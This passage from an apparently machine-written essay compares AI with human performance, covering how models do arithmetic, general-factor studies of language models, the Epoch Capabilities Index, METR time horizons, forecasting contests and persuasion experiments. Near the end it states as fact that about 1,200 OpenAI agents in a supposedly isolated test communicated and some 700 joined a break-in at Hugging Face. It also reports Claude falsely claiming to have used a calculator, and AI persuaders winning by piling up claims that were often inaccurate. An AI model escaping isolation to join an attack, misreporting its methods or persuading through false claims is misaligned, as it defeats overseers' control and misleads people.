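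Wei supplied the method, and the network had to learn to copy it. The grid contains every product of two digits, and the training examples show the correct next step. Bai and colleagues also helped their networks, by providing the working or the running totals. The two papers disagree about why transformers fail, but in both, the way the researchers set up the task mattered far more than the size of the network.

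### With working, with tools and without either

Language models have become much better at arithmetic since 2023, largely because newer ones can write out long working before they answer. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested the same models with different amounts of this written reasoning. An answer counted as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

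| Model and amount of reasoning | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% |

GPT-5 went from getting about one product in seven right to getting nearly all of them right because it used more steps on each problem. The extra reasoning gives a model something like pencil and paper, which Devi didn't use.

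Long sums remained a problem. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on adding two numbers. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The one exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It could pass the sum to an ordinary program and only had to write the correct instruction, which makes it more like the clerk with a calculator than like Devi.

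Tools can also give a model a place to work out an answer instead of supplying the answer. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave networks an external memory that they could read and write, and taught them to use it for long multiplication. Some of the networks, of a type called Mamba, were trained to multiply numbers of up to ten digits by numbers of one or two digits, and remained highly accurate on numbers of up to 1,000 digits.

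By late 2026, the best models made few mistakes. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 of 220 problems right in a test of products with numbers of up to 20 digits and sums with numbers of up to 1,000 digits. Its three errors were all on very long sums and had the same form as correct answers, so a reader couldn't have spotted them without checking. The test had only 20 problems for each length of number. A model with an error rate of about 14% would still have a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. A calculator's makers can prove from the circuit's design that it adds correctly, so they don't rely on samples. *Sketchpad* tries to bring a similar guarantee to a small model by having it work through certified procedures in short steps, 56 of them for 74,829 × 6,153. That model got all 220 problems right.

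### Six billion multiplications to add 36 and 59

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how three medium-sized models add numbers from 0 to 99. One of them, GPT-J, has about 6 billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. It does roughly 6 billion multiplications for each token (a word or piece of a word), yet it got only 80.5% of these sums right. Llama 3.1, a later model of similar size, got 98%.

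The chip's multiplications combine and transform the long lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model, whether that text is a sum or a poem. They are not steps in the sum itself. Any skill at addition has to come from patterns that training has built out of these multiplications. A faster chip would run those patterns sooner but wouldn't correct them. The nanosecond in the comparison with Devi is therefore the processor's time, and it shouldn't be credited to a language model running on that processor unless the model passes the problem to a program that uses the multiplying circuit directly.

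Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number partly as a position on a line, which reflects its size, and partly as positions on several dials, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 36 and 59, a model in effect turns the dials. The ten-mark dial starts at 6 and turns 9 further, to 5, and the hundred-mark dial starts at 36 and turns 59 further, to 95. To check that GPT-J uses this arrangement, the researchers gave it a sum and replaced its internal representation of the first number with the line-and-dials version of a different number. The model's preference shifted towards the answer for the new number almost as much as when they copied in the model's own full representation of that number. The line and dials explained less of the model's behaviour in some other tasks, such as division.

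Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same sum. One path in the network estimates the rough size of the answer, while another works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. This resembles the line and the ten-mark dial, though the model and the method of analysis are different. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned its explanations from what people write but had to develop its own way of doing the sum. A model's account of how it calculates is therefore no more reliable than Devi's. In another test, Claude claimed to have used a calculator to find the cosine of a large number, although it didn't have one.

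The fuller report, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, shows that the part of the network that adds 6 and 9 also becomes active when nobody has asked for a sum. For example, it becomes active when the model predicts the year in an academic citation to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995, which the model predicts. When the researchers replaced the part for 6 + 9 with the part for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model first has to detect that addition is appropriate and which numbers to add, and the researchers don't yet understand how it does so.

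## Measuring general-purpose AI against people

A language model can translate, write programs and answer questions about law, while a calculator can only do arithmetic. A model that does better than others at one of these tasks often does better at the rest, and people who do well at one mental task similarly tend to do well at others. If both patterns have the same cause, putting people and language models on one scale is easier to justify than putting people and calculators on one.

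### What people's test scores have in common

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the general factor in 1904 to explain why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between two such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

Factor analysis gives each test a loading, which is its correlation with the general factor. The square of the loading is the share of the differences in people's scores on that test that the factor accounts for. If three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the shares are 64%, 49% and 25%, which average 46%. The average for people is usually 40% to 50%.

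The calculation doesn't show why the scores correlate. Spearman thought a kind of mental energy drives every task. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that tests might correlate because they draw on some of the same small abilities. For example, crosswords and long division both require concentration, so people who concentrate well will tend to do better on both, even if general intelligence doesn't exist. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the well-established correlation from the unestablished claim that a single mental capacity causes it.

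A general factor can also exist at any level of ability. A group of machines could have a very strong one and still be worse than people at everything. A class of six-year-olds can have one, and Ilić and Gignac cite studies that found one in dogs and deer. They point out that computer scientists usually use "general intelligence" to mean human-level ability, while psychologists use it to mean that different abilities vary together.

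### The same pattern in language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in language models listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They started with 3,862 models in March 2024 and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Each model had scores on 12 tests of mathematics, history, specialist knowledge and everyday reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66% of the differences in the models' scores, more than it does in people.

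Below the general factor, the grouping of abilities seemed to match the human pattern less closely. Ilić and Gignac predicted four groups of abilities from the CHC model, but fitting that structure to the data gave impossible results, including negative variances. They then tried other arrangements until one fitted, with a general factor and a smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading. Researchers can usually get a decent fit by adjusting a model to data they have already seen, so this result needs confirmation from new data.

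The correlations are high partly because of the tests. Models don't get tired, so they can answer hundreds or thousands of questions per test, which reduces the effect of luck. All 12 tests were also in written form, and none involved spatial puzzles. When people take only the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test, their scores correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, which is closer to the figure for models.

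Later studies of other models and tests had similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the differences in their scores. The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, so a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a programming test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

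The number of factors found depends on the tests used. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), whereas Ilić and Gignac found one. The blog attributes the difference to a lack of variety in both sets of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble a good variety of tests for people, and AI systems may need a different variety.

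### Large feet and good reading

Among children aged 5 to 11, those with larger feet read better because they tend to be older and have spent more time at school. Within a class of eight-year-olds, the correlation mostly disappears.

Krakauer points out that early language models are bad at everything and recent ones are good at nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate across a sample that covers several years. Krakauer therefore analysed shorter periods separately, using four benchmarks. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one component accounted for 92% of the differences in their scores. The figure was 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four from the period after that, when companies began to train models to reason at length.

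This could mean that models have become more specialised, but the last figure provides almost no evidence of that. With four models, the largest component must account for at least a third of the differences even if the tests have nothing in common. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small for a statistical conclusion. The 92% for the first period is more informative because the models span about a year, so differences in age can explain less of the result.

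Size is another possible explanation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor among models mostly reflects their number of parameters. He built a statistical model in which size affects several abilities, and these abilities, plus measurement error, determine the test scores. The dominant factor then disappeared, and the statistical model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the existing method he compared it with. Ilić and Gignac's data suggest a smaller role for size. In their sample, the number of parameters had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor, which accounts for only 29% of the variance in that factor.

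Someone who believes in a single ability could accept Kearns's result and say that size produces that ability. *Epoch AI's Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds in which the scores would look almost the same. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated and developers have to work on each one separately, but they improve them all at once because customers want them all.

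Epoch AI found that one main component accounted for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. In the remaining variation, a second component, barely distinguishable from noise, separated out models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these models were versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and the benefits apparently hadn't spread to everything else. This is weak evidence for the contingent world, as Epoch AI says.

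Correlations between benchmarks are useful for prediction: a new language model that does well in mathematics will very likely do well in history too. Finding out whether extra training in mathematics would improve its history requires an experiment on one model rather than a comparison of many. The prediction also depends on what people have chosen to build. If half of the 591 machines had been calculators and chess programs, the general factor would have been much weaker.

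### How a capabilities index works

If one number predicts most benchmark scores, someone can try to estimate it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's ability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%.
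- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope. With a steep slope, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them.

The formula can be used to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. A middling model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 2. It scores 50% on the hard one, so that benchmark's difficulty must also be 2. A newer model, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 88%, so its ability is 4. The formula then predicts that it would score about 98% on the easy benchmark.

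Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They adjusted every ability, difficulty and slope until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They had to choose the scale's zero and the size of its unit themselves, because the data don't determine either. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave each prediction unchanged.

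In the published ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September 2026. Epoch says that a 10-point increase should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so the ECI is meant to be an interval scale in Stevens's terms. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the equal intervals come from the assumptions of the statistical model, as they do with IQ. A different curve could fit the same scores and give different intervals.

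Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the ECI ignores speed, and a narrow system can get a low score despite being excellent at its speciality.

The single ability is only an approximation, even for language models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves recognising places in images. The approximation breaks down when the sample includes people, because who does better reverses from one task to another, as it did with the toddler and the draughts-playing computer. In 2024, ordinary adults could solve abstract visual puzzles that the best language models could not, but did little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions that the models often got right.

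### Whether a test measures the same thing in both

An arithmetic test in French measures arithmetic in pupils who speak French, but mostly measures French in pupils who don't. A test avoids this problem if it has what psychologists call measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparisons between people and language models require measurement invariance.

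Suppose a person's expected score on a vocabulary test is 20 + 10 × verbal ability, while a model's is 60 + 2 × verbal ability because it has seen most of the words during training. If both score 80, the person's ability is 6 and the model's is 10. If both score 64, the person's is 4.4 and the model's is 2. Treating equal scores as equal abilities would therefore underrate the model relative to the person at 80 and overrate it at 64. Researchers look for such differences by estimating the starting value (here 20 or 60) and the loading (10 or 2) separately for each group.

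The most direct tests of invariance between people and models have used personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the loadings for models differed substantially from those for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises another study, in which three models tended to agree with statements that contradict each other. Their answers were consistent by a common measure of reliability but didn't fall into the five groups that people's answers do. A test can therefore appear reliable when given to a model without measuring the trait it measures in people.

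A model that agrees with everything on a personality questionnaire may still do arithmetic correctly. For ability tests, researchers have mostly studied whether the questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) examined 18 models in three school subjects and found none reliable enough to replace people in trials of new questions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews evidence that the order of difficulty for models often largely matches the order for people, though how closely varies widely between tests and subjects. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, ten models consistently made the questions look easier than they were for people.

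In these results, the difficulty of school questions for models partly matches their difficulty for people, so Moravec's reversed order of difficulty doesn't hold for them. But the match is too loose to justify interpreting a model's score like a pupil's. The same problem affects Hendrycks and colleagues' ten human abilities, since a model can match an adult's score on a test without having the ability that the test measures in adults.

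### How long the task would take a person

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses people only to grade the difficulty of tasks, which avoids the question of what a test measures in a machine. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds at half of the programming tasks that take an expert an hour, its horizon is about an hour.

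The researchers first timed experts on tasks that took from seconds to many hours. *Epoch AI's METR Time Horizons* explains that they then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from four to eight. In the following example, the horizon is one hour and the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

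| Expert's time for the task | Model's odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

This model's 80% horizon is only 15 minutes, and that is the relevant figure for anyone who needs dependable work. A "one-hour horizon" doesn't mean that one can safely give the model an hour of work.

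A time horizon uses the length of the tasks a model completes to measure their difficulty. It does not measure the model's speed, so a model with a four-hour horizon has the same horizon whether it finishes a four-hour task in ten minutes or two days.

In January, METR (2026) reported 50% horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It couldn't be more precise because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, according to *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more.

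The figures are uncertain even below that limit. METR (2026) reports that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double some of their 80% horizons. The type of task matters far more than the choice of curve. A separate METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a horizon of 320 minutes on software might manage only three to eight minutes on such tasks, so a time horizon is incomplete unless the type of task is given.

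The same trend can look different on the time horizon and the ECI. When the ECI was launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI, so steady progress on the ECI appears as exponential growth in hours. If that relation still held, GPT-6 Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would mean 3.4 doublings and a horizon of roughly 30 to 38 hours. METR's tasks couldn't confirm or refute this estimate.

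### How a time horizon can become infinite

A calculator has an infinite time horizon for multiplication. If multiplying two 13-digit numbers takes a person ten minutes, a list of 1,000 such problems takes nearly 167 hours and a list of a million takes about 19 years of uninterrupted work. The calculator completes every list without an error, so its success rate never falls to half, however long the list is.

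In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) compares the time horizon to an engineer's mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine stops failing. If a system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, its time horizon grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

| Chance of getting through an hour's worth of work | 50% time horizon |
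|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 99% | 69 hours |
| 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 100% | infinite |

Reliability, in the left-hand column, rises from 90% to its maximum of 100% while the time horizon, in the right-hand column, goes to infinity, as in Hutter's chess world. Ord borrows a distinction from physics between a coordinate singularity, which is an infinity that comes from the choice of measure and vanishes under a different one, and an essential singularity, which remains. An infinite time horizon is a coordinate singularity, because the same result measured as reliability is just 100% at a certain kind of task.

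Changing the measure only sometimes removes an infinity. Ord calls two measures "similar" if either one growing without limit means that the other does too. The time horizon is similar to its logarithm, since a quantity can't become infinite while its logarithm stays finite, but it isn't similar to the success rate. Someone who sees a graph shoot upwards can therefore ask whether a reasonable alternative measure would have to do the same.

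Ord adds that a system with an infinite horizon on METR's tasks might still be unable to keep learning, learn from few examples or be creative, and that other systems might solve much harder computer problems with much less computing. Treating an infinite horizon as infinite intelligence would be a mistake, like judging a calculator infinitely intelligent because of its skill at arithmetic.

### Counting actions

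ARC-AGI-3 also uses people as a yardstick, but it counts actions instead of hours. A player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions, and every move costs one action. Under the rules that ARC Prize published when it launched the test in March 2026, the score for a completed level was:

(actions in the human baseline / actions the machine used)²

If the baseline was 30 actions, a machine that used 60 got 25% for the level, and one that used 300 got 1%. Squaring the ratio penalizes wasted moves heavily, so a machine that wins by trying everything scores very little. Thinking time doesn't affect the score.

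The total score can't exceed 100%, so a machine that matched the human baseline on every level would get the same total as one that needed only half as many actions on each. The raw action counts show this difference, and unlike most test scores, they form a ratio scale. ARC Prize used them to compare GPT-6 Astra with the median tested person.

Astra's two totals came from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it can remember. The 62.7% is from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives a like-for-like comparison with other models, and the 99.9% is from one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The same model's two scores differ by more than the entire score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which was about 30% in July. One has to decide whether to measure the model alone or with its memory tools, just as one has to decide whether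 a person may use pencil and paper.

### When no person can supply the reference

In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed general scales that grade a task's demands, such as attention, knowledge or reasoning, from level 0 to level 5 and above. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half of the time. The levels are meant to reflect how many people could meet the demand. On the base-10 version that Romero and colleagues started from, a tenth as many people succeed at each step up, so in a world of 8.2 billion people, fewer than one would be expected to succeed ten steps above a level that everyone can meet.

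| Level | Share of people who would succeed | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 820 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | fewer than 1 |

A task that exactly one living person can do is at level 9.9. A task that nobody can do has no finite level, because the logarithm of zero isn't a number. With the bases that Romero and colleagues estimated, the human range ends at about level 6.6 for volume, 8.1 for attention and 14 for knowledge. Level 12 could still mean a feat that one person in a trillion could manage, but there aren't a trillion people to compare with. The number would come from extending a formula, like a rating for perfect chess worked out from the mistakes of human players. The label "5 and above" avoids this problem by putting everything from very rare human feats to impossible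 ones in one category.

The time horizon becomes impractical to measure when tasks are very long. If METR wanted 228 tasks that each take an expert 1,000 hours, timing one person on each would require 228,000 hours, or about 114 years of full-time work. A task that no person can finish has no human completion time to measure, even in principle. Someone could only guess, for example, that a team of mathematicians would have needed ten years to find a certain proof.

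People can often check an answer that they couldn't have found, such as the two factors of a very long number. If a machine produces a correct proof that mathematicians have sought for decades, they can say that it is ahead of them on that problem, but not how far ahead, because they can't tell whether it only just managed the proof or could have done something far harder. They also can't use this method where nobody can check the answer.

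The ECI can continue upwards without measuring people, since it needs only machines with different scores and questions with known answers. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks and can add harder ones as the old ones become too easy. But the ECI's unit is a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A future model at 200 would be two and a half such gaps above GPT-5, and nobody could convert that into a multiple of the distance between an average person and Einstein, because neither is on the scale.

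## How much room lies above human performance, and what that means for risk

A machine can outperform people at a task only as far as the task leaves room above human performance. No machine can improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses or on the correct answer to a multiplication, but chess programs kept getting stronger long after they had passed the best human players.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that most tasks that matter leave little room to outperform people. If they are right, a machine could be far better than people at chess but have hardly any advantage in politics.

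### Three kinds of limit

They argue that computation limits human performance at chess, the nature of the task limits it at writing, and missing knowledge limits it in medicine. A faster machine can overcome only some of these limits. It can play better chess by examining more positions, but it's hard to imagine a letter of condolence that human readers would find a thousand times better than the best that people write. Extra thought also can't supply missing medical knowledge.

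Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess. They think many others have high irreducible error, meaning error that no reasoner can remove because the outcome is partly random or the information doesn't exist, and that people are already close to that limit.

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, and nothing anyone could learn beforehand would improve on that figure. A common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which for one question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better.

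| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |

The best possible forecaster averages 0.21 on such questions, and no amount of intelligence can lower that. Someone who gives the favourite a 60% chance scores only 0.01 worse on average. Someone who gives it 90% does no better than a forecaster who always says 50%.

On this basis, the essay predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It also predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Neither prediction has an end date, so evidence can refute them but can't yet confirm them.

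### Why the limit might be higher

The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. The best forecaster in a village will usually lose to the best in a city, who will lose to the best in the world. Around 1980, an observer might have thought that professional pundits were as accurate as forecasters could get. Researchers later identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with unusually accurate records, and then found ways to combine them into better teams. There is also no reason to expect that evolution on the African savanna produced the best possible forecasters.

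These arguments show that earlier observers would have been wrong to declare a limit. They give little evidence of how much room is left, because performance would also keep improving as it approached a ceiling. The group concedes that forecasting may be closer to its maximum than, say, energy generation.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* tries to estimate how much better than humans a forecaster could be. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote the AI Futures Project's reply. He starts with a 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets (where people bet on events) beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football and 6% for film revenues. Reeves takes this as a sign that little predictable variation is left.

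Alexander objects that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. In the football data, the markets beat always guessing 50% by about 0.04 Brier points. Professionals beat the same baseline by about 0.13 on the mostly geopolitical questions of Metaculus, a forecasting platform. This difference is a good reason not to assume that the limit on predicting football also applies to politics, but it doesn't show that anyone could do much better than the professionals.

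For that, he uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, Metaculus's professionals about 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then supposes that the best possible AI would improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance did, or that forecasters are as far from perfection as chess champions are. The last column shows the average probability such an AI would give to an event that does happen and that a good market puts at 50%.

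| Assumed room above the best people | AI's highest score | AI's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The gain from simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| The gain from good superforecasters to the best team | 65 | 56% |
| The gap between top human chess and the best possible play | 85 | 62% |

He admits that several of the inputs are guesses, some made with help from AI. The range is still informative because even his most generous assumption leaves the AI far from certainty.

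A small advantage can be worth a lot to someone who can use it often. A bettor who wins 54% of bets at even odds expects to gain only 8p for each £1 staked. Over 1,000 independent £1 bets, the expected gain is £80, with less than a 1% chance of losing money overall.

### Forecasting: roughly level

In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By September, headlines suggested it already had. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup on 5 September, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

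The Cup is a poor test of the prediction, though. It covers many kinds of events besides geopolitics, it ranks individual entrants, and most of the people who enter aren't professionals or don't answer every question. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot came 37th out of 551 in the summer of 2025. That put it in the top 7%, but it also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, even though its author works with one of the companies whose AI did well.

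ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate their performance to newer questions. Many of the questions also come from data series such as share prices, where looking up past values helps a lot.

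*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) comes closest to matching the prediction's terms. It compares a team of ten Metaculus professionals with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
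| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, though that doesn't prove the teams were equally good. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. So the forecasting prediction has held up in its fairest test so far, but a sceptic who cites the table has to explain why a 20-point gap closed within about a year.

Both sides would expect bots to catch up with people if AI keeps improving, but they disagree about whether bots would then pull far ahead. A score that stays near zero for several seasons while the models get much better would support Narayanan and Kapoor, and a large positive score would refute them.

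Forecasting also doesn't fit neatly into one of the three kinds of limit. Some errors come from information that exists but that nobody had time to read, rather than from randomness. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week. One AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. On such questions people are limited by computation, as they are in chess, so a faster reader can remove error that looked irreducible.

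AI also has weaknesses within forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites experts who said AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Someone choosing between plans needs this kind of forecast most.

### Persuasion: ahead, but not at human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with a persuader. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation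 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The changes are relative to a chat about a neutral topic. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

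The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested an AI that had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and at about the same speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, even though its conversations were slightly longer and it therefore wrote roughly 350 words to their 280.

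The AI's advantage appears to have come mostly from making more factual claims. At full speed it made about 37 per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's opinions moved than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were wrong.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Canvassers from a fundraising company raised the average donation by about 7p, and the AI raised it by about 21p. When the researchers contacted participants again months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

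None of this quite fits the prediction. Changing one's mind about a policy isn't an action, and it may well be in one's interest. Giving away a few pence costs something, but many people are glad to help children. A fraud victim who hands over their savings would be a clear case, but an experiment that tried to produce such a case would be hard to justify.

The human persuaders also worked alone, without tools. The platform blocked copying and pasting and stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply. The AI's lead seems to come from sending more claims, and a team with prepared paragraphs could have sent many more than these persuaders did. The prediction about acting against one's interest therefore still stands. But the broader idea behind it, that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion, looks weaker, at least for short written conversations.

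### Two routes to catastrophe

People who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe often imagine a machine that thinks far better than anyone and finds strategies people couldn't foresee, let alone counter. This scenario requires both quality superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, and tasks on which it is possible to do much better than people do.

Irreducible error makes this route harder. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and even a perfect planner can get each one right only 80% of the time. The whole plan would work about 11% of the time. A good planner would prepare for failures and adapt, so the real chance might be much higher, but better thinking alone can't guarantee success.

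The other route needs only human-level work, done much faster or by many copies. If someone could try that ten-step plan 20 times independently, the chance of at least one success would be about 90%. Repeated attempts wouldn't work if the first failure alerted everyone, but for many kinds of fraud and intrusion, an attacker loses little by failing.

The slowed-down AI in the persuasion experiments is a good example of the second route, because it was no better than a coached debater. At 14 minutes per conversation, a debater could talk to about 34 people in an eight-hour day. Ten thousand copies of the AI, running day and night, could talk to about a million people a day. A fraudster couldn't hire ten thousand world-class debaters, because there aren't that many and most would refuse the work. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a shortage of human workers has historically limited influence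 campaigns and scams.

Two cases from 2026 show the effects of speed and numbers outside experiments. In the first, AI agents helped to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. Porting, which means rewriting software for another language or system, suits fast workers because they can check the new version against the old one. The second case was a break-in at Hugging Face in July. METR reported the following month that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated test had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined in the break-in. These numbers don't measure each agent's skill, but they show that an attack can have as many participants as a medium-sized company has employees, without anyone having to recruit them.

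Extra copies don't always help. In Wilson's forecasting contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 per question, much worse than the ten best. Copies of one good model avoid that problem but tend to share its mistakes.

### What doesn't speed up

If only part of a job can go faster, the rest sets a limit. The formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

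Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the part that speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of the job that speeds up | That part 10 times faster | That part a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

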